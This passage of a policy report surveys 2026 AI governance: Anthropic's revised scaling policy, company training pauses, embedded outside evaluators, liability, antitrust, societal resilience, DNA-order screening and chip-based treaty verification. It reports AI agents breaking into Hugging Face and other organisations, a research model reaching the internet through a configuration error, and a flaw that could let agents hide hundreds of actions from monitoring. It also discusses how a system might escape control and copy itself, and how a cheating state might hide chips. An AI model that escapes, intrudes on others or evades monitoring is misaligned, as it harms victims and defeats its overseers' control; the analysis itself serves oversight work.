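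This explains why the promise had become hard to keep, but it is a weak argument for dropping it. A promise not to build a model would matter precisely when the developer cannot protect the model from theft by a foreign state. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Anthropic's better defence is that a pause by one company would have let less careful competitors take the lead.

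The policy did have some effect at the levels where compliance was not too burdensome. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, Anthropic developed better filters for dangerous requests and switched on the full set of protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and California, New York and the EU later made such frameworks compulsory.

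SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, which has the side effect of giving them a legal reason to promise less. Anthropic meets the legal requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and can revise its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as it likes. The policy's changelog lists four further versions between April and July.

The Risk Reports have given outsiders specific claims to dispute. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was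 low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Version 3.0 does not require the company to stop in response to either finding.

### The pauses of 2026

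Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, both it and OpenAI stopped some of their work.

| Company | Trigger | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on models close to release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run waited until 28 August |
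| Anthropic, August | Incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations | Outside hacking tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI named both August triggers in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* and Axios both give the length of that pause. Anthropic described its own slowdown on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

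OpenAI's September pause in training led to security repairs. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

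The public had to rely on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier. The day before this disclosure, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

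These pauses show that a leading developer will stop for days or weeks to fix a fault that could embarrass it again. None of them limited how capable the next model could be, so they fall well short of what most advocates of a slowdown mean by restraint.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged companies to slow the improvement of their models. He wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing this access immediately,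 whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Then, on 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and for each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also leaves open who pays the evaluators, how much they may see and to whom they report, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Companies can therefore satisfy the accord by doing much less than Amodei described.

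Anthropic has done the most so far. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, has a much more limited role and needs permission to publish.

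On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this access falls short of what Altman pledged. He points out that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the accord and does not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

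A METR study that began before the pledge shows what such access can reveal. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence came from unreleased models, so it would have been very hard for outsiders to find this out.

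The public still cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, and that the causes were commercially sensitive (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The first reason is serious, but a company could use it to withhold almost anything important about its research.

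Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to decline the work if it were bound by the rules for financial auditors. METR also has few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. That dependence weakens Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

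Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further problem. METR refuses payment, but developers give it access and free use of their models (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

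Auditors compare a company's claims with a standard, but Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good test score may only mean that training has taught the model to pass the test. She therefore wants companies to publish evidence that many researchers can debate before anyone relies on auditors to certify that a model is safe. Evaluators can still do simpler things well, such as confirming that a pause took place or that a company reported all its incidents.

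### Liability and insurance

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator tells it how. In an ordinary American negligence case, the victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The victim's lawyer can use safety frameworks and evaluators' reports to show what a careful developer would have done.

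Insurance makes a developer pay every year for the risk of a distant lawsuit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $10 billion and estimates a 2 percent chance each year of a claim for the full amount, or 0.5 percent if the developer adopts certain safeguards. The safeguards would cut the annual premium from $200 million to $50 million, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. The developer would save money by adopting them if they cost less than $150 million a year. The insurer would also have its own reason to send inspectors.

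Insurers usually estimate the probability of a loss from past claims, and there are hardly any for frontier AI. A bigger problem is that a catastrophe could cost far more than any company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm to others is $5 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million. It would refuse to pay $2 billion for a precaution that removed the risk, although the public would gain from it. An insurer likewise has no financial incentive to prevent losses above the policy's limit.

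The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million. If it also has a 1 percent chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind, a $100 million penalty for the minor accident would make the developer bear that $1 million in advance. Judges would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, which they may be reluctant to do.

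The nuclear industry has a stronger insurance system. The Price-Anderson Act requires American reactor owners to buy private insurance and to help pay when an accident at another owner's plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. In exchange, the act caps their liability. But Congress had to pass a law to create this system, and without a similar law, an AI company can choose to carry less insurance.

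### Agreements between competitors

In his essay, Amodei also called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. Anthropic's old promise was so hard to keep because it would have meant falling behind.

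An agreement between AI companies to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay better products can look like a cartel. Good intentions are unlikely to excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen competition, so the engineers could not justify their ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

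This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could also agree to delay safety measures that cost them money and call this responsible coordination.

Companies have several options that are legally safer than agreeing to slow down together. Each can slow down on its own, and others can follow as long as they have not agreed to do so. They can usually share testing methods and warnings about incidents if they avoid subjects such as prices. They can also lobby together for a law that slows everyone. Before making an agreement, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would object, though a favourable answer does not stop customers or competitors from suing.

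The government could give companies more antitrust protection without a new statute. The Defense Production Act lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who take part a defence against antitrust claims. Companies could therefore agree to slow down together without action by Congress, but they would need the cooperation of an administration that opposes slowing down. No court has decided whether a narrow agreement, such as a two-month delay to finish safety tests, would be lawful without that protection.

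### Employees

Frontier companies depend on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. Reis (2025) argues in the position paper *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them, so pressure has to come partly from workers. Her main precedent is from 2018, when Google employees pushed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. She concedes that resistance seems to have weakened since then, even as companies have taken on more military work.

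Staff became more vocal in 2026. An employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", supported slowing AI development. Amodei published his essay after researchers had left Anthropic and publicly warned of existential danger. The timing suggests that the researchers influenced him, but that summer's hacking incidents alone gave him enough reason to write it.

Speaking out can put an employee's job at risk. Weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to talk to such groups. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking honestly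 with them.

Employees may also be losing leverage. Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People often exaggerate such gains. But if AI takes over much of the research, a threat to resign will matter less, so employees who want a binding promise from their company have a reason to demand it soon.

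### When self-restraint holds

The prisoner's dilemma in the first section can show when a promise between rivals will last. Suppose a company earns 4 a month while everyone shows restraint, 5 while it races in secret, and 2 once the others notice and start racing too. Restraint earns it 48 over a year. Cheating that stays hidden for *k* months earns

5*k* + 2(12 − *k*)

which is more than 48 only if *k* is greater than 8. A company that expects its rivals to notice within eight months therefore does better to keep the promise. But if it expects the race to be over in six months, it gains by cheating as soon as it can hide it for more than four.

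Rivals are also less likely to all keep their word when there are more of them. If each is 90 percent likely to do so, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 73 percent with three rivals and 35 percent with ten. For now, a frontier AI company has closer to three rivals than ten.

Experience in two other industries suggests that self-regulation also needs inspections and real penalties. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American reactor operators founded an institute to inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. A federal regulator with the power to shut reactors backed the institute. The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, initially without outside inspection or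 real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it.

Anthropic's pause promise resembled the chemical programme. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so Anthropic could break the promise with little risk of exposure, while keeping it could have meant losing its position. Its main competitors had not made the same promise, and the US government was moving away from regulation. Anthropic had little to gain by keeping the promise until it became a burden.

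By August, however, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which left victims who could complain and incidents that newspapers could easily explain. One company's accident made the whole industry look careless. The threat of law also became more credible as European officials demanded documents and the Federal Trade Commission investigated the leading developers. The pauses were also comparatively easy for the companies to accept, because they lasted only days or weeks, both companies slowed down at around the same time, and a developer whose agents escape has its own reasons to repair its systems.

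By the same reasoning, companies will stop briefly after a visible accident but will not hold back for long to prevent one. Embedded evaluators could encourage longer restraint by making breaches easier to see, provided they can report them. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand internal records, which should make promises riskier to break. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would make a long pause harder, because the company would also have to justify it to investors who bought shares expecting growth.

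## Protecting society without restraining development

Companies, like governments, find it hard to hold back AI development for long. Supporters of resilience would let developers build what they like, and would prepare hospitals, software, laboratories and emergency services for the harm AI could cause. This route seems to need the least agreement of the six, because a city, for example, can buy backup power for its hospitals without approval from the Chinese government, the US Senate or OpenAI.

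### The case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and think the main defences against misuse belong outside the models. For example, an attacker might ask an AI model for a persuasive email, intending to trick an employee into giving away a password. A marketing department might make much the same request, and the model cannot distinguish the two. If it refuses both, it blocks useful work. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training protect the employee whichever model wrote the email.

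Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", their term for policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as chip export controls, licences and bans on publishing model weights. Since the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, they expect enforcement to become increasingly intrusive. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one could expose all its users, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A single leak could also defeat the policy and leave society unprepared. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they estimate that models anyone can download are a few months behind the best ones, which is about as long as they think restrictions can delay access.

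Experts disagree about whether AI could be catastrophic, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the matter soon. They therefore prefer measures that are feasible because people on both sides can accept them. For example, a senator who doesn't believe in superintelligence can still vote to protect hospitals from hackers.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, provide a way to look for such measures. They compare limits on AI to cutting carbon emissions, and "adaptation" to preparing for a warmer climate. Adaptation takes AI's capabilities and their spread as given, and reduces the harm at three later points:

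| | Attack on a power grid | AI making important decisions without effective oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Detect intruders early and prosecute attackers across borders | Limit automation in some roles until systems prove trustworthy |
| Defend against the first harm | Use AI to find and repair security flaws | Require human approval and audit decisions before acting on them |
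| Remedy the damage | Keep backup power and rehearse restarting the grid | Remove the system from its role and share reports of failures |

Bernardi and colleagues describe a resilient society as one that can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current efforts are uneven and largely untested.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a programme called "d/acc", which favours technologies that protect people over those that help attackers or central authorities. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, according to the P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism*. Buterin wants decentralised defences because an authority that controls everyone's protection could use it against them.

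Besides defence, Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) proposes making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If liability is not enough, he would add a worldwide "soft pause", a mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut available compute by at least 90 percent for a year or two. The pause would require about as much international agreement as the treaties that building resilience was meant to avoid.

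### Finding and repairing software flaws

AI can find security flaws in software much faster than people, which helps defenders if they repair the flaws before attackers find them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find and repair flaws. Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change, and volunteers maintain much of it.

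So far, repair has lagged far behind discovery. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked 217 as fixed. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes. The ledger understates the benefit because it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

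AI companies supply the tools for this work, but maintainers have to check each report, then write and test the repair. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. Every company that uses the software benefits from a repair, even if it paid nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay. Some large companies are paying anyway. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into the Lightwell project, whose early adopters include large banks. Lightwell has fixed more than 400 flaws since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

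None of this requires a treaty or a law. But a repair protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers get equally good tools six months after defenders do. If it takes one month to find a flaw, three to repair it and four for hospitals and schools to install the new version, those hospitals and schools are exposed for two months. Even finding the flaw instantly would leave them exposed for one month. More maintainers and more technical staff in hospitals would help more than a model that finds flaws faster.

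### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who uses AI to design a dangerous virus still has to make it. Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and then ships, holds or refuses the order.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that companies with about 80 percent of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House went further. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers new benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. Violators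 can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Privately funded buyers can still order synthetic DNA from a supplier that does not screen. The biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt also warns that a terrorist could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall, another biosecurity researcher, points out that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The screening software also needs constant upkeep. In October 2025 researchers showed that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past it, though companies released fixes before the study appeared (Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*).

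Suppliers pay most of the cost of screening, so those that skip it can undercut those that don't. Taxpayers have to fund the federal institute that tests the software, and Congress has not guaranteed the money. Screening benefits everyone a pandemic might reach. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, estimates that each £1 spent on screening prevents £3.50 in losses for Britain alone.

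Screening orders for dangerous sequences is only as effective as the weakest supplier, since a determined buyer will look for one that does not screen. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screen and each of those stops 90 percent of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier is stopped 72 percent of the time. A buyer who tries up to three suppliers then succeeds 63 percent of the time if refusals have no consequences. If the police have an even chance of finding the buyer after each refusal, that falls to 42 percent. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one attempt, so Monrad and colleagues want buyers to be unsure which ones those are.

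Other countries therefore have to take part. China has about 34 percent of the world's nucleic acid suppliers and no compulsory national screening scheme, although two of its largest suppliers, BGI and GenScript, have joined a voluntary one. Britain is considering a law (The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could spread screening by requiring it of anyone who sells to Americans, much as the EU uses access to its market to spread its rules. Suppliers with no American customers could ignore the requirement.

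Still, this agreement should be much easier to reach than a limit on training. ChinaTalk argues that each government gains from screening at home whether or not the other does, since neither wants a pandemic to start on its territory. A state gains almost nothing by letting its DNA suppliers skip screening, whereas a state that races alone in the game from the first section may gain a great deal. Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills to cover private buyers, but these will lapse in January, and NTI wants the new Congress to pass a combined version early.

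### Incident reports and emergency response

When harm gets past these defences, the people who could contain it need to know quickly. The developer has to report what happened, a public authority has to warn others at risk, and hospitals, cloud companies and power operators have to act on the warning. Reporting costs a developer little, but governments and infrastructure operators pay much more for emergency staff, spare equipment and drills. Much of the benefit from that spending goes to others who would have been hit next by the same failure.

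By late 2026, the reporting side of this system was further along than the response side. California's reporting rule was in force, and New York's was due to take effect in January. But developers can report only what they notice, and a report to a regulator helps a hospital only if someone passes on the warning and the hospital has a plan. Mengesha's proposed registry of emergency plans is meant to identify such gaps in advance.

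Each government can prepare for local emergencies on its own. But if a model copies itself to data centres in several countries, officials and companies in all of them may have to shut it down within hours. They would need to agree beforehand on who can give the order, and the announced channel between Washington and Beijing does not settle that.

### Why governments neglect it

A government can build resilience with little help from its rivals, but it needs a great deal from its own departments. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government has become bad at all three because veto points have accumulated over decades. They think this makes restrictions on AI companies look attractive, because a president can sometimes impose them alone. To build resilience, they want Washington to get better at ordinary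 policymaking, which is a worthy aim but would take a long time.

Voters give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. In a 2009 study of American disaster policy, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage, yet found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness. Divided government makes this worse, because preparation fails if it is left out of the budget, even if nobody votes against it.

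### When harm spreads faster than repair

Critics of relying on defence argue that it will usually come too late. Attackers can use a new tool the day they get it, while institutions need months or years to respond. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90 percent of vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and that AI may create new risks faster than institutions can adapt. Learning from the first harm also doesn't help if that harm is irreversible.

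Defenders can respond well where damage can be undone. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan observe that these became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders can examine their own systems from the inside. The pair concede that attackers were well ahead at times in the early internet, and they don't expect a smooth transition this time. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, rejects their view of AI but suggests their policies may still be right, because slowing defensive AI would be especially dangerous if attackers' abilities were growing unusually fast.

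This reply depends on defenders getting the best tools first, which someone has to arrange. Project Glasswing gives Mythos to chosen partners, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing new models in stages so that society can prepare. Both mildly limit who may use a model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time, so even their approach works better with a little restraint from developers.

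A system that escapes its operators' control is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning its true probability may be zero. They expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done well on minor ones, and to shut down or redesign one that misbehaves. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and think other AI systems can help detect it. If a system escapes, better cybersecurity should limit what it can do.

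This approach is weak because it assumes that people decide what a system can reach. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had never given them access. Stronger security might have kept them out, which supports the case for resilience against systems of that ability. But a system that finds new flaws faster than its defenders can repair them could keep copying itself to new machines. Defenders might then have to rely on AI systems with the same faults, or switch off networks that hospitals and power companies need.

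### Which risks remain

| Risk | What resilience can do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and terrorists using AI | Make attacks harder and limit the damage | Attacks that come before the defences, and pathogens made without ordered DNA |
| Loss of control | Contain weaker systems and restore services | A system that outperforms its defenders |
| War between great powers | Keep essential services running under cyberattack | The race itself and the use of AI weapons |
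| Power in few hands | Give more people access to capable AI | The advantage of whoever has the best unreleased system |

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for resilience offers little guidance on the third of these risks. On the fourth, their advice conflicts with the plans of people who fear superintelligence. They want governments to encourage competition and openly released models, which would stop a few companies from controlling AI, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government cannot recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

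## Whether rivals can check each other's compliance

Resilience does not stop the race between great powers. Only restraint on both sides would, and neither government will hold back for long if it cannot tell whether the other is doing the same. A shared interest in avoiding disaster is enough for a treaty if the two governments can check each other's compliance without relying on trust; otherwise distrust alone rules one out, however frightened both are.

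The checks don't have to be perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a state gets 4 from mutual restraint, 5 from racing alone and 2 from a mutual race. Suppose there is a probability *d* that its rival discovers a secret project early enough to start racing too. Cheating then earns an average of

5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 5 − 3*d*

which is less than 4 if *d* is above one third. If racing alone is worth 10, *d* has to be above three quarters. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance therefore need much better verification than leaders who expect it to bring a modest advantage.

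### The tasks and the tools

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared training runs took place as described, that the resulting models obey the rules, that known data centres are not also doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A rival that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so even perfect monitoring of declared sites would achieve little if the rival could train its model elsewhere.

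The paper, a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowing, interviews and espionage. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance alone, and treat satellite images and inspections for hidden sites as useful supplements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable now to speculative, and found that those a treaty most needs are the least mature.

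| Tool | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Trade records exist; a full register is only proposed |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | Exists |
| Security features inside chips | What code and data a chip has used | Limited versions and prototypes exist; versions fit for a treaty are only proposed |
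| Network taps and power sensors | Whether a site's activity matches its declaration | Only proposed as a complete system |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present, and whether they are switched off | Exists in other fields and needs no new technology |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Anything that someone involved knows or has written down | Exists, with uncertain results |

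### Counting chips and finding sites

New chips are the easiest to track because so few factories can make them. Production depends on TSMC, ASML and the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. A register could identify every new chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this technically sufficient today, since governments could halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

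A registered chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari rates this as achievable soon and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Chips that companies have already bought are a much bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of them, though it looked just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would reduce the number of unexplained chips to around a million. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful and estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent, which would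 still leave about 300,000 missing.

Finding hidden chips depends on finding the buildings that hold them. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its fairly small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its power use does not stand out from that of millions of ordinary businesses.

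These findings apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a state could conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They also note that the 10 MW figure comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Hiding a very large site creates its own problems. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers the case of 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be difficult. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, interruptions occurred every three hours on average, and even a failed cable is hard to replace inside a sealed underwater capsule. Satellites could also observe the shipyards, and only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power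 cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more probably build underground or inside a building that looks like a factory.

### What better algorithms do to detection

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10²⁵ operations. One chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 290,000 days to finish such a run, so a secret project with about 2,900 chips could finish in 100 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, the project would then need about 970 chips to get the same result in the same time, or about 50 if they became sixty times as efficient. Both rates are published estimates, and MIRI's draft treaty relies on the lower one. The table assumes that each chip draws one kilowatt and costs $30,000.

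| Algorithms | Chips for 100 days | Power | Cost of chips | Chance of finding the site from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | $87 million | Poor, since it is already well below 10 MW |
| Three times better | 970 | 1 MW | $29 million | Very poor, since the cooling looks ordinary |
| Sixty times better | 50 | 0.05 MW | $1.5 million | Practically none |

A run ten times larger, at 10²⁶ operations, would take 29,000 chips, which satellites should find unless the builder hides them well. A threefold improvement would cut that to 9,700, about the smallest number satellites can reliably detect, and a sixtyfold improvement would cut it to fewer than 500. Whether satellite images can support a limit on runs of that size for even a year depends on which estimate is more accurate.

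A cheat can make the site even smaller by taking longer or by dividing the work among several sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has shown that this works for frontier models, but if it does, the 2,900 chips could be split among thirty containers, each in a different town.

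Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, as MIRI proposes, but research is even harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers need many more chips to learn which ideas still work at large scale, so a ban might stop those experiments even if it missed the smaller ones. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

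### Watching what chips do

Inspectors can count the chips at a known site but cannot see what they are computing. One proposal is to have the chips record this themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then sign a certificate stating what code and data produced a model. Confidential computing lets a verifier test a model without seeing its weights. Some AI chips already have versions of both features, mainly to protect cloud customers' data. But Ansari notes that confidential computing does not yet work across many AI chips at once, which a frontier training run requires.

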